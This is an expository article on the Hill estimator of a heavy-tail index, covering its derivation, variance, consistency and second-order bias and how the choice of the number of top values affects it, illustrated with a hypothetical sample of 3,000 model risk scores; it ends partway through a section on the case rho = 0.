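# The Hill estimator of a positive tail index and the choice of how many top values to use

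## What is a tail index?

The Hill estimator is a statistical method for estimating the tail index γ (gamma), a positive number that measures how slowly the probability of very large values falls as the values increase. The index is larger when extreme values are more common. The statistician Bruce Hill published the method in 1975, and it is now a standard tool for studying floods, insurance claims and market losses, where the questions tend to concern events larger than any on record.

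Someone with a few thousand measurements may need to know about an event that happens once in a hundred thousand tries. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) gives the example of dams, dikes and insurance reserves, which have to withstand floods and losses that may be larger than any seen so far. The Dutch government's flood standard, cited in *A Survey of Hill’s Estimator* (Vollmer, 2003), is a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a given year, and no river gauge has ten thousand years of readings. Software testing has the same gap. Test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

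Counting occurrences in a sample does not help estimate the probability of a very rare event. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 97% of samples of 3,000 will not contain it, and we cannot tell from such a sample whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The remaining option is to find a pattern in the large values that did occur and extend it. For one important class of distributions, the tail index is the main parameter of that pattern.

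### Exceedance probabilities, quantiles and sorted values

Let F(x) be the probability that a random quantity X is at most x. The exceedance probability of x is 1 − F(x), the probability that X is larger than x. A quantile is the inverse of this, the level that X exceeds with a given small probability. The builder of a dike needs a quantile to decide how high to make it, while an insurer with a fixed reserve needs the probability that a loss will exceed that reserve.

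Order statistics are the sample values in sorted order. In a sample of n, X(1) is the largest value, X(2) the next largest, and X(n) the smallest, and k is the number of top values used in an estimate. Sorted values already give rough estimates of quantiles. In a sample of 3,000, thirty values lie above X(31), so X(31) is a fair estimate of the level with a 1% exceedance probability. This method doesn't work for probabilities below about 1 in 3,000, because the sample has only 3,000 values.

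Notation differs between papers. Vollmer follows Hill in numbering the sample values from the largest down and remarks that this is not the usual order. Paulauskas and Vaičiulis (2015), in *Several new tail index estimators*, number them from the smallest up. Vollmer also uses k for the size of the whole sample and r for the number of top values.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest tail of the relevant kind belongs to the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest possible value u, and above u its exceedance probability is a pure power of x:

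P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−1/γ), for x ≥ u.

Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, trace the power law to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1895 described incomes with a histogram that is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The probability of exceeding a given value is also a straight line on such axes, with slope −1/γ.

This distribution is useful for extrapolation because the proportion of values above a level that also exceed a given multiple of it is the same at every level in the tail. When γ = 0.5, a quarter of the values above any level exceed twice that level, because 2^(−2) = 1/4, whether the level is 10 or 10 million. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the proportion depends on the level. About 37% of the values above 1 exceed 2, but only about one in 22,000 of the values above 10 exceeds 20. In a Pareto tail, proportions learned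 at moderate levels therefore also apply beyond the largest value in the sample.

The mean of the values above a level u′ is also proportional to that level. Charpentier and Flachaire give it as u′/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, which is twice the level at γ = 0.5 and ten times the level at γ = 0.9. When γ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average does not converge however large the sample.

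Turning the formula round gives the quantile. The level that X exceeds with probability ε is

x = u · ε^(−γ).

If the target becomes 100 times rarer, so that ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the quantile grows by a factor of 100^γ. This factor is 10 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 1, and it does not depend on the starting value u or the original ε. In concrete terms, the tail index determines how much the quantile grows for a given increase in rarity.

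### Regular variation

Hardly any real quantity follows a Pareto distribution all the way down. Small incomes and small insurance claims have their own patterns, which have no bearing on the extremes. The theory therefore asks only that the tail approach a power law eventually. A distribution has a regularly varying tail if

1 − F(x) = x^(−1/γ) L(x),

where L is a slowly varying function. That means that for any fixed multiplier t, the ratio L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows.

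L may settle to a constant or keep changing forever, as long as it changes slowly enough. The distribution with 1 − F(x) = 1/(1 + x²) has γ = 0.5 and L(x) = x²/(1 + x²), which approaches 1. It is 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 10. The logarithm also varies slowly enough, but its relative growth shrinks very gradually. Doubling x raises log x by 10% when x is a thousand, and still by 5% when x is a million. Second-order regular variation describes how fast the tail approaches a pure power law, and the bias of the Hill estimator depends on that speed.

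An equivalent definition uses the ratios of values above a high threshold to the threshold itself (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026, *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*). As the threshold rises, the distribution of these ratios converges to a Pareto distribution with the same γ and smallest value 1. In terms of quantiles, if U(t) is the level exceeded with probability 1/t, then U(tx)/U(t) tends to x^γ as t grows. The 10-fold and 100-fold figures, which are exact for the Pareto distribution, therefore hold in the limit for any regularly varying tail.

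Because the tail index is defined by a limit, a distribution can have one even if it follows a power law only at very high values. Charpentier and Flachaire suggest that in practice distributions are Pareto only very high up, "say above the 99.9% quantile". That figure is an illustration, but in a sample of 3,000 it would leave about three usable values. In a construction by Gösgens and colleagues, any distribution can be kept up to its 1-in-3-million level and replaced beyond it by a power law with any γ. The result is regularly varying with that γ, yet a sample of 3,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of containing even one value from the power-law part. So no finite sample can establish a tail index without the further assumption that the power law already holds, at least roughly, within the range of the data.

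### Three kinds of tail

If the maximum of a growing sample, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to the Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull family. This is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the founding result of extreme value theory. The sign of a single parameter, the extreme value index ξ (xi), distinguishes the three families. The survey *Extremes and regular variation* (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2020) associates a positive index with a power tail, zero with an exponential tail, and a negative index with a finite upper end-point.

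Student's t distribution, the normal distribution and the uniform distribution are familiar examples of the three cases. For each distribution, the table gives the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds and the level that one in 100,000 exceeds.

| Distribution | ξ | 1-in-1,000 level | 1-in-100,000 level | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 22.3 | 223.6 | 10.0 |
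| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 3.09 | 4.26 | 1.38 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 1.001 |

Student's t resembles the normal distribution near its centre and is not a Pareto distribution, but this far into the tail it shows the 10-fold growth that γ = 0.5 implies. The normal distribution also has no upper limit, but its tail falls faster than any power of x.

A positive tail index is harder to distinguish from zero in data than the table suggests. The log-normal distribution (the logarithm of X is normal) has ξ = 0, but its tail can look like a power law over a long range. Estimates from real data are also often close to zero. For example, *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall under asymptotic independence* (2017) quotes earlier estimates of 0.1082 for daily rainfall in the Netherlands and 0.066 for the south-west of England. With ξ = 0.1082, a downpour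 100 times rarer would in the limit be only about 1.6 times as heavy.

When ξ is positive, it equals γ. The Hill estimator applies only in this case, as *Divergence based Robust Estimation of the Tail Index* (2014) points out. Its formula can only return a positive number, so a positive estimate is not evidence that the tail is a power law.

### One name for two numbers

From here on, γ is the tail index and α = 1/γ is the tail exponent. A heavier tail has a larger γ and a smaller α. In the literature, "tail index" can mean either γ or α.

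Bladt and Øhlenschlæger call γ the tail index, while Gösgens and colleagues use that name for α, as do Paulauskas and Vaičiulis. Paulauskas and Vaičiulis call γ the extreme value index, as does *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026). Vollmer writes of estimating "the tail index α (or equivalently 1/α)". *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) notes that researchers working with fully specified models call the extreme value index the shape parameter. Bingham and Ostaszewski use α for the exponent of the Fréchet distribution and, a few lines later, for its reciprocal, the extreme value index.

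People get confused about whether a larger tail index means a thinner or a fatter tail. *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective* introduces the tail index as α, the maximal order of finite moments, so a larger value means a thinner tail, but it then states that a greater tail index means a fatter one.

If a paper reports a tail index of 0.5 and means γ, a reader who takes the figure for α will conclude that γ = 2, and will expect an event 100 times rarer to be 10,000 times as large when it is only 10 times as large. Work on networks and in physics often quotes a third number, the exponent of the probability density, which for a Pareto distribution is α + 1. The same tail can therefore be reported as 0.5, 2 or 3. It is safer to identify the index from the formula than from its name. The exceedance probability is written with x^(−1/γ) or x^(−α), and the density with x^(−α−1).

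### Three thousand scores

Most of the calculations that follow use one hypothetical example. The data are 3,000 independent positive risk scores, each measuring how close a model comes to failure on one input, with no upper limit. We take the 30 largest scores and use the next largest, X(31), as the threshold. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios of those 30 scores to the threshold, and in this example it is 0.5.

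Suppose that 0.5 is exactly right and that the power law holds from the threshold upwards. Then about a quarter of the scores above the threshold, seven or eight of the 30, should be more than twice the threshold. About 1% of all scores exceed the threshold, so a 1-in-10,000 score is 100 times rarer and should be about 10 times the threshold, and a 1-in-a-million score should be about 100 times the threshold.

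If the true γ is 0.6, the 1-in-10,000 score rises from 10 to about 16 times the threshold, and the 1-in-a-million score from 100 to about 250 times. Gösgens and colleagues stress that underestimating γ (in their terms, overestimating α) is more harmful than overestimating it. An estimate that is too low makes catastrophes look rarer than they are, possibly by orders of magnitude, while one that is too high leads to a conservative but safe design. With thirty values, an error of 0.1 in either direction would not be unusual.

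## How does the Hill estimator work?

Suppose that a value X follows a Pareto distribution above a threshold u. The logarithm of its ratio to the threshold then follows an exponential distribution:

P(log(X/u) > y) = e^(−y/γ), for y ≥ 0.

The mean of this exponential distribution is γ, so an average of such log-ratios estimates the tail index. With X(k+1) as the threshold, the Hill estimator is

H = (1/k) × [log(X(1)/X(k+1)) + log(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + log(X(k)/X(k+1))].

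The logarithms are natural. Gösgens and colleagues use X(k) as the threshold but still divide by k, so the last term of their sum is always zero. With the same 30 ratios of the risk scores, their formula gives 0.484 instead of 0.5. The difference shrinks as k grows.

### Hill's derivation

Hill derived the formula by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. He wanted to learn about the tail without choosing a distribution for the rest of the sample. According to Vollmer's account of the 1975 paper, Hill assumes only that the exceedance probability equals C·x^(−1/γ) for x above some level D, where C is an unknown constant, and that X(k+1) lies above D.

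Once we know X(k+1), the k values above it are like k independent draws from the part of the distribution beyond that point, sorted by size. The constant C cancels when we divide by the threshold, so each log-ratio y has the density (1/γ)·e^(−y/γ). Let S be the sum of the k log-ratios. The likelihood is the product of the k densities, and its logarithm is

log-likelihood = −k·log γ − S/γ.

Its slope with respect to γ is −k/γ + S/γ², which is positive when γ is below S/k and negative when γ is above it. The maximum is therefore at γ = S/k, which is H.

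This likelihood depends on the data only through k and S. If the tail is Pareto above the threshold, two samples with the same k and the same average log-ratio give the same information about γ, even if their individual values differ. The individual values still help to check whether the Pareto assumption is reasonable.

### A calculation by hand

If the six largest values in a sample are 50, 20, 18, 12, 11 and 10, the threshold for k = 5 is 10.

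| i | X(i) | log(X(i)/10) | i·log(X(i)/X(i+1)) | H from the top i values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.693 | 0.211 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.588 | 1.216 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.182 | 0.348 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.095 | 0.477 | 0.634 |

The log-ratios in the third column add up to 3.168 before rounding, and a fifth of that is 0.634. The estimated tail exponent is 1/0.634, or about 1.58. The largest value accounts for half of the sum, but the logarithm limits its influence. If the largest value were 500 instead of 50, H would rise from 0.634 to 1.09, while the ordinary average of the five values would rise from 22 to 112.

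### Spacings between neighbouring values

The fourth column has the same total as the third. The log-ratios overlap: the step from 11 down to 10 is part of all five of them, the step from 12 to 11 is part of four, and the step from 50 to 20 is part of only one. Adding up the log-ratios is therefore the same as adding up the steps between neighbours, each multiplied by its rank i. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, give this second form of the estimator:

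H = (1/k) × [1·log(X(1)/X(2)) + 2·log(X(2)/X(3)) + … + k·log(X(k)/X(k+1))].

The terms in the brackets are the scaled spacings. For exact Pareto data they are independent, and each has an exponential distribution with mean γ. This follows from a result about sorted exponential samples that Alfréd Rényi published in 1953.

For Pareto data, the log-ratios of the top k values to their threshold have the same distribution as the lifetimes of k light bulbs, if those lifetimes are independent and exponential with mean γ. The first failure comes after γ/k on average, because any of the k bulbs may fail first. Exponential lifetimes have no memory, so the k − 1 surviving bulbs are as good as new, and the next wait averages γ/(k − 1) however long the first one was. The wait for the last bulb averages γ. Since log(X(i)/X(i+1)) corresponds to the wait while i bulbs are burning, its mean is γ/i, and multiplying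 it by i gives a mean of γ for every i.

With γ = 0.5, the logarithms of the two largest values differ by 0.5 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.65. The logarithms of X(30) and X(31) differ by only 0.5/30 on average, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.7%. The values are closer together near the threshold than at the top, and multiplying the difference between the logarithms of X(i) and X(i+1) by i gives every difference the same average, 0.5.

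The last column of the table is the running average of the fourth. Raising k by one adds one term and leaves the earlier terms unchanged, so estimates at neighbouring values of k have nearly all their terms in common.

### The exact distribution for Pareto data

A sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1 has a gamma distribution with shape k, whose mean and variance are both k. For exact Pareto data, kH/γ is such a sum. It follows that

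mean of H = γ, variance of H = γ²/k.

The standard deviation of the Hill estimate is γ/√k, so the relative error depends only on k and not on the sample size n. It is 45% with five values, 18% with thirty and 10% with a hundred. The top thirty values from a sample of 3,000 give the same relative precision as the top thirty from 3 million, as long as both samples are Pareto above their thresholds.

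If the true γ for the risk scores is 0.5 and k = 30, H has a standard deviation of 0.091. Under the gamma distribution, H would differ from the true value by more than 0.1 in about 27% of such samples.

Under these conditions, H is unbiased but 1/H is too high on average. Vollmer calculates its average as α·k/(k − 1), which is about 3% above α with thirty values and 25% above it with five. Estimating the tail exponent as 1/H therefore makes the tail look slightly too thin on average.

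Real tails are only approximately Pareto. Under a smoothness condition on the quantile function, Boucheron and Thomas show that H is still an average of k independent terms, given the threshold. Each term is close to an exponential variable, but its mean is γ plus a deviation that depends on how far out the threshold lies. The variance of H therefore stays near γ²/k, and the average deviation is its bias.

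### Consistency

An estimator is consistent if it converges in probability to the true value as the sample grows. In 1982 the statistician David Mason proved that H is a consistent estimator of γ for every regularly varying tail, provided that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. The choice k = √n meets both conditions. It uses 55 of 3,000 values (1.8%) and 1,732 of 3 million (0.06%).

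*On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) gives a third formula for H, which helps explain the two conditions. For each multiplier x above 1, let s(x) be the share of the top k values that exceed x times the threshold. Then H is the integral of s(x)/x from 1 to infinity. If s(x) were exactly x^(−1/γ), the integral would be γ. Replacing s(x) with x^(−1/γ) takes two approximations, and each requires one of Mason's conditions.

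The observed share first has to be close to the true probability that a value above the threshold also exceeds x times the threshold. The law of large numbers ensures this when k is large. If k stays at 30 while the sample grows from 3,000 to 3 million, the threshold moves from the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-100,000 level, where the power law should fit better. But H is still an average of 30 random terms, so its standard deviation stays near 18% of γ. Vollmer notes that with a fixed number of top values, the estimator converges to a gamma distribution rather than to a single number.

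The true probability also has to be close to x^(−1/γ). Regular variation guarantees this only in the limit of high thresholds, and the threshold keeps rising only if k/n goes to zero. The distribution with exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²), for which γ = 0.5, is simple enough to work out in full. If we always use the top fraction p of the sample, H converges to

−log(1 − p)/(2p).

This is 0.693 for the top half, 0.527 for the top tenth and 0.5025 for the top hundredth. More data do not help if p stays fixed, because the top half of a billion values still gives 0.693.

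The same reasoning applies to data that consist of maxima, such as the highest river level of each year. Neves and Xu (2025), in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, apply Hill's formula to the largest of these maxima. Their consistency proof also reduces the log-ratios to γ times those of a standard Pareto sample. The average of the Pareto log-ratios converges to 1 by the law of large numbers, so the estimator converges to γ.

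Mason's theorem has a converse. If H converges to a positive finite number for every choice of k that meets the two conditions, the tail must be regularly varying. In 1988, Deheuvels, Haeusler and Mason proved the stronger result that H converges to γ with probability one if k also grows faster than log log n. This condition is mild because log log n grows slowly, from 2.1 for 3,000 values to 2.7 for 3 million.

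None of these consistency results gives a rate of convergence. Boucheron and Thomas point out that for any rule for choosing k, and any γ, there is a regularly varying distribution for which the bias shrinks arbitrarily slowly. Consistency therefore puts no bound on the error in a sample of 3,000.

### Asymptotic normality

Because H is an average of k nearly independent terms, the central limit theorem suggests that for large k its errors should be roughly normal:

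√k·(H − γ) → normal distribution with mean 0 and variance γ².

This is a stronger claim than consistency, and regular variation alone does not guarantee it. The random error of H shrinks like 1/√k. If the bias shrinks more slowly, multiplying by √k makes it grow, and the distribution is no longer centred at zero. The extra assumption must keep the bias small compared with 1/√k.

In the example with exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²), the bias is about k/(4n) when k/n is small. The product of √k and the bias goes to zero only if k grows more slowly than n^(2/3). With n = 3,000 and k = 30, the bias is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.091, so the normal approximation would be centred almost exactly at the true value.

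In 1985, Erich Haeusler and Jozef Teugels gave a general condition for calculating how fast k may grow if the slowly varying factor L is known, though in practice it is not. Vollmer reports several of their cases. If L approaches a constant at the speed of a power of x, k may grow like some power of n, as in the example above. If L is a power of log x, k must grow more slowly than (log n)². When the sample grows from 3,000 to 3 million, n^(2/3) increases from 208 to about 20,800, while (log n)² increases only from 64 to 222. These are growth rates, not recommended values of k, but they show that a thousandfold increase in data may allow only a small increase in k when L changes slowly.

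In 1998, Laurens de Haan and Sidney Resnick studied which assumptions make the Hill estimator H asymptotically normal. The standard assumption is second-order regular variation, which provides a function A(t), tending to zero, that measures the error of the power-law approximation at the level exceeded with probability 1/t. If √k·A(n/k) tends to zero, the scaled error √k(H − γ) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ². If √k·A(n/k) tends to another finite number, the limit is still normal with variance γ², but its mean is nonzero because the bias does not become negligible relative to the random error.

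De Haan and Resnick also showed that H has a normal limiting distribution under weaker assumptions if the centre may change with n. However, a moving centre is of little use for estimating γ. In 1995, Csörgő and Viharos constructed a regularly varying tail for which H, with k = n^(2/3), has no useful limiting distribution, whatever centre and scale one chooses.

### Scale invariance

The Hill estimator is scale invariant. Multiplying every value in the sample by the same positive constant does not change the ratios X(i)/X(k+1), so H does not change either. In an example from Gösgens and colleagues, an insurer gets the same tail index whether it measures losses in dollars or in millions of dollars.

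Other changes to the data do affect the estimate. Raising every value to a power b multiplies every log-ratio by b, so H is also multiplied by b. If the estimate for the 3,000 risk scores is 0.5, it is 1 for their squares and 0.25 for their square roots. The tail index is a property of the scores on a particular scale, so redefining the score by a power changes the index too. Adding a constant to every value also changes the log-ratios, but not all by the same factor.

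### Comparison with Pickands' estimator

For exact Pareto data, the Hill estimator has variance γ²/k at every k. This is the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator of γ can have when it uses only the k log-ratios.

James Pickands published a rival estimator in the same year as Hill. It uses only three of the sorted values:

(1/log 2) × log[(X(m) − X(2m)) / (X(2m) − X(4m))].

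On the invented numbers with m = 1, the values are 50, 20 and 12, and the estimate is log(30/8)/log 2, or 1.91. Hill's formula applied to the same top four values, with 12 as the threshold, gives 0.78.

For exact Pareto data with γ = 0.5, a large-sample approximation gives Pickands' estimator a standard deviation of about 0.7 when it uses the top 32 values, compared with 0.09 for the Hill estimator. Pickands' estimator would need about 1,800 values to match the precision that the Hill estimator gets from 30. In a sample of 3,000, that is more than half the data, and most of those values would lie outside the tail.

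Pickands' estimator works for all three kinds of tail, not only for power laws. Adding a constant to every value also leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in the differences. This generality makes it less precise. Estimators can also be compared fairly using different numbers of top values. De Haan and Peng compared several by mean squared error in 1998 and, according to a summary by Gösgens and colleagues, found that the best k differs from one estimator to another.

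Gösgens and colleagues judge estimators by how often they underestimate γ, since this is the dangerous error. The probability of an underestimate can fall exponentially as k grows, but only if a scale-invariant estimator is biased upward by a fixed proportion. The simplest way to add this bias is to multiply H by a constant slightly above 1. They prove that no other scale-invariant estimator using the same top k values can make the probability fall at a faster exponential rate without a larger upward bias. For a similarly adjusted version of Pickands' estimator with the same bias, the probability falls strictly more slowly.

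The proof compares two tails, one slightly heavier than the other. Occasionally, a sample from the heavier tail has top values spaced like those of a typical sample from the lighter one. The spacing representation gives the probability of such a sample, which falls exponentially with k. Any scale-invariant estimator depends only on the ratios of the top values, so it gives the same estimate for both samples, which is too low for the heavier tail. The result concerns how fast such probabilities fall when k is large, so it does not show that the Hill estimator is best at k = 30.

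The theorem requires scale invariance, because the size of the threshold would otherwise help to tell the two tails apart. Gösgens and colleagues give an estimator that uses the size of the threshold. Apart from a constant factor, it estimates γ as log X(k) divided by log(n/k), and in the limit it does better than the adjusted Hill estimator on both bias and the probability of an underestimate. But the estimate depends on the unit of measurement. With n = 3,000, k = 30 and a threshold of 10, it is 0.5. If we express the same data in units ten times smaller, the threshold becomes 100 and the estimate becomes 1. In units ten times larger, the estimate is 0. The effect fades very slowly as n/k grows. Even when n/k is a million, a tenfold change of unit moves the estimate by 0.17.

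## Why does the estimate drift as more values are used?

Every scaled spacing has mean γ if the data are exactly Pareto, but real tails fit the power law less well towards the middle of the distribution. A larger k brings in more values from there. Their scaled spacings have a mean different from γ, and H moves towards it.

The drift can be large even in an ordinary distribution. Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom has γ = 0.25, but in a large sample H averages 0.287 when computed from the top 1% of the values and 0.416 from the top 10%.

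Liang and Nolde (2026), in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models*, use a formula from 1999 for how the discrepancy builds up. The mean of the jth scaled spacing, the one between X(j) and X(j+1), is approximately

γ + b·(j/(k+1))^(−ρ).

Here b is the discrepancy near the threshold, and ρ (rho) is a negative number that depends on the distribution. If ρ = −1, the discrepancy is proportional to the rank j, so with k = 30 the top spacing has about 3% of the discrepancy found at the threshold. If ρ = −0.25, the top spacing has 42% of it. Even the largest values are then affected, and dropping lower values removes only part of the problem.

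The drift is hard to see in individual spacings because an exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, which easily hides a 20% change in the mean. Vollmer notes that the exponential fit worsens very gradually as more values are included.

### The second-order condition

Regular variation puts no limit on how slowly the quantile ratio U(tx)/U(t) approaches x^γ. The second-order condition describes the remaining error. It requires a function A(t), which tends to zero and eventually keeps the same sign, and a number ρ ≤ 0 such that for every x > 0

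[U(tx)/U(t) − x^γ] / A(t) → x^γ·(x^ρ − 1)/ρ.

Paulauskas and Vaičiulis use this form. For the Hill estimator it is easier to work with logarithms, as Caeiro, Gomes and Henriques Rodrigues (2008), in *Reduced-bias tail index estimators under a third order framework*, do. For large t, their version amounts to

log U(tx) − log U(t) ≈ γ·log x + A(t)·(x^ρ − 1)/ρ.

The first term on the right is the pure power law, and the second is the departure from it, whose size and sign depend on the rate function A(t). The second-order parameter ρ determines how fast the departure fades, because |A| is regularly varying with index ρ. At a level 100 times rarer, the departure is about 100 times smaller if ρ = −1, but only about 3 times smaller if ρ = −0.25.

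*Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) points out that an exact Pareto distribution does not satisfy the condition. This distribution has no second-order term for A to measure.

### The Hall class

Most worked results assume a more specific form, which goes back to a 1982 paper by the statistician Peter Hall:

U(t) = C·t^γ·(1 + γβt^ρ/ρ + …), with ρ < 0.

The dots stand for terms that vanish faster. Taking logarithms and comparing the result with the second-order condition gives

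A(t) = γβt^ρ.

The constant β (beta) is the second-order scale. Two distributions can have the same ρ but very different values of β, and their errors then shrink at the same rate from different starting values.

The distribution with exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²) belongs to this class. Its quantile function is U(t) = √(t − 1), which is approximately √t·(1 − 1/(2t)). Matching the terms gives γ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and β = 1.

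Some papers, including Vollmer's survey, also write the class in terms of exceedance probabilities, as C·x^(−α)·(1 + D·x^(−β) + …). In that notation β is an exponent instead of a scale, and the parameter called ρ here equals −β/α. A reader who uses a value of β from one paper in another without checking the formula will get wrong results.

### Deriving the bias

Take a threshold at U(t). A value above it exceeds U(t·e^y) with probability e^(−y), since the first level has exceedance probability 1/t and the second has 1/(t·e^y). So each value above the threshold behaves like U(t·e^E), where E is an exponential variable with mean 1. Putting x = e^E into the logarithmic form of the second-order condition gives

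log-ratio to the threshold ≈ γE + A(t)·(e^(ρE) − 1)/ρ.

The Hill estimator averages these log-ratios. The first term has mean γ. For the second, the mean of e^(ρE) is 1/(1 − ρ), and therefore the mean of (e^(ρE) − 1)/ρ is also 1/(1 − ρ). In a sample of n, the threshold X(k+1) lies near the level exceeded with probability k/n, so t is about n/k. The result is

bias of H ≈ A(n/k)/(1 − ρ).

In the Hall class this equals γβ(n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ). Caeiro and colleagues give the same expression as the dominant part of the bias.

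The spacings give the same answer. The discrepancy at rank j is roughly A(n/k)(j/k)^(−ρ), and the factor (j/k)^(−ρ) averages about 1/(1 − ρ) over the k ranks. The bias of H is therefore half the discrepancy at the threshold when ρ = −1, and 80% of it when ρ = −0.25.

### How large the bias is in a sample of 3,000

Dividing the bias by γ gives the relative bias, β·(k/n)^(−ρ)/(1 − ρ), which does not depend on γ. The table shows this relative bias for n = 3,000 and β = 1, next to the relative standard deviation of H for Pareto data. The Burr distribution, with exceedance probability (1 + x^(−ρ/γ))^(1/ρ), also has β = 1, and its relative bias can be calculated exactly in the large-sample limit. The figures in brackets are these exact values at the same k/n.

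| k | Standard deviation | Bias, ρ = −1 | Bias, ρ = −0.5 | Bias, ρ = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 0.5% (0.5%) | 7% (7%) | 25% (34%) |
| 300 | 6% | 5% (5%) | 21% (28%) | 45% (86%) |
| 1,000 | 3% | 17% (22%) | 38% (70%) | 61% (178%) |

The formula is accurate only when the bias is small, because it keeps only the leading term of the error, and the top third of the sample includes values from outside the tail. At ρ = −0.25, the formula's value is already too low at k = 30, and at k = 1,000 it misses most of the bias. The larger entries are best read as a sign that the estimate is useless.

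As k rises, the standard deviation falls and the bias grows, so the best k is an intermediate value that depends on ρ. At ρ = −1, going from 30 values to 300 cuts the standard deviation by two-thirds but introduces a 5% bias. At ρ = −0.25, the bias is larger than the standard deviation in every row.

For the 3,000 risk scores, the top 30 give H = 0.5. If the scores follow a Burr distribution and we ignore random error, the true γ is 0.497 when ρ = −1 and 0.37 when ρ = −0.25. Both cases give the same estimate at k = 30, but at k = 300, H would average 0.52 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The rise to 0.69 is large enough to see above the random error, and it is a warning that the estimate at k = 30 may be biased too.

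A larger sample reduces the bias only slowly when ρ is close to zero. If k stays at 30 while the sample grows from 3,000 to 3 million, the relative bias given by the formula shrinks by a factor of 1,000 at ρ = −1, but only by a factor of 5.6, from 25% to 4.5%, at ρ = −0.25.

### Values of ρ for familiar distributions

Caeiro and colleagues list ρ for several standard models. It is −1 for the Fréchet distribution, −γ for the generalized Pareto distribution and −2/ν for Student's t with ν degrees of freedom. The Burr distribution can have any negative ρ, whatever its γ, which makes it popular in simulations. The table also gives the large-sample average of H for some examples.

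| Distribution | γ | ρ | H from the top 1% | H from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0.5 | −1 | 0.501 | 0.513 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | −1 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Generalized Pareto | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.536 | 0.639 |
| Burr | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.287 | 0.416 |

The first two rows have the same γ and ρ, but at the top 10% the bias is nearly seven times larger for Student's t. The difference comes from β, which is 0.5 for the Fréchet distribution and 3 for this Student's t. The generalized Pareto distribution is an ordinary Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, so its entire bias comes from the shift.

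For Student's t, ρ moves towards zero as ν grows and the tail gets thinner. The correction to the power law shrinks like x^(−2) for every ν, but x grows only like t^(1/ν), so when ν is large, the correction becomes small only at much rarer levels. The Hill estimator can therefore be difficult to use on samples with a small positive γ, even when they come from a textbook distribution.

Liang and Nolde tested the estimator on these problem cases, drawing 1,000 samples of 500 values from each of several Student's t and Burr distributions with ρ between −1 and −1/3. The Hill estimator had the smallest variance of the three estimators they compared, but its bias could be substantial when ρ was close to zero. The other two estimators correct for the bias, but doing so increases their variance.

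### The sign of the bias

H is too high in every row of the table because β is positive for all of these distributions. For example, the exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²) is always below its limiting power law x^(−2), but its ratio to the power law rises towards 1 as x grows. At moderate x the probability therefore falls more slowly than the power law, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

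The opposite happens when the exceedance probability approaches its power law from above. For example, suppose the risk scores are a mixture, with 99% from a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.25 and 1% from one with γ = 0.5, both starting at 1. The heavier component dominates far enough into the tail, so the mixture has γ = 0.5. But most of the top 1% of scores still come from the lighter component, so H computed from that top 1% averages only 0.274.

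Extrapolating from that estimate would put the 1-in-a-million score at about 12.5 times the threshold. The true level is about 31 times the threshold, and scores above the predicted level occur about 6.5 times as often as predicted. The problem comes from β, which is −9,900. It cannot be detected from ρ, which is −1, the same as for the Fréchet distribution. With a β of this size, the bias formula is meaningless at k = 30 and becomes accurate only at levels far beyond the sample.

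A negative bias in H makes 1/H overestimate the tail exponent α. Gösgens and colleagues show that if an estimator returns (1 + θ)α instead of α, the extrapolated probability of exceeding x times the threshold is too small by a factor of x^(θα), which grows without limit as x increases. With α = 2 and an estimate that is 20% too high, the probability is about 6 times too small at 100 times the threshold and about 16 times too small at 1,000 times the threshold.

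When A is negative, a larger k makes 1/H more likely to exceed α, because the random error shrinks around a biased value. Gösgens and colleagues show that if √k·|A(n/k)| is large and A is negative, 1/H exceeds α with probability close to 1. If A is positive and √k·A(n/k) grows without limit, that probability falls roughly like e^(−k·r²/2), where r is the relative bias of H. A positive A therefore gives some protection, much as multiplying H by a constant above 1 would, but we can't choose the sign of A, and a few dozen top values are a poor basis for estimating it.

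### When ρ is zero

The hardest case is ρ = 0, where A(t) fades more slowly than any power of t. This happens when the slowly varying factor L contains logarithms. As ρ tends to zero, (x^ρ − 1)/ρ tends to log x, and the second-order approximation becomes

log U(tx) − log U(t) ≈ (γ + A(t))·log x.

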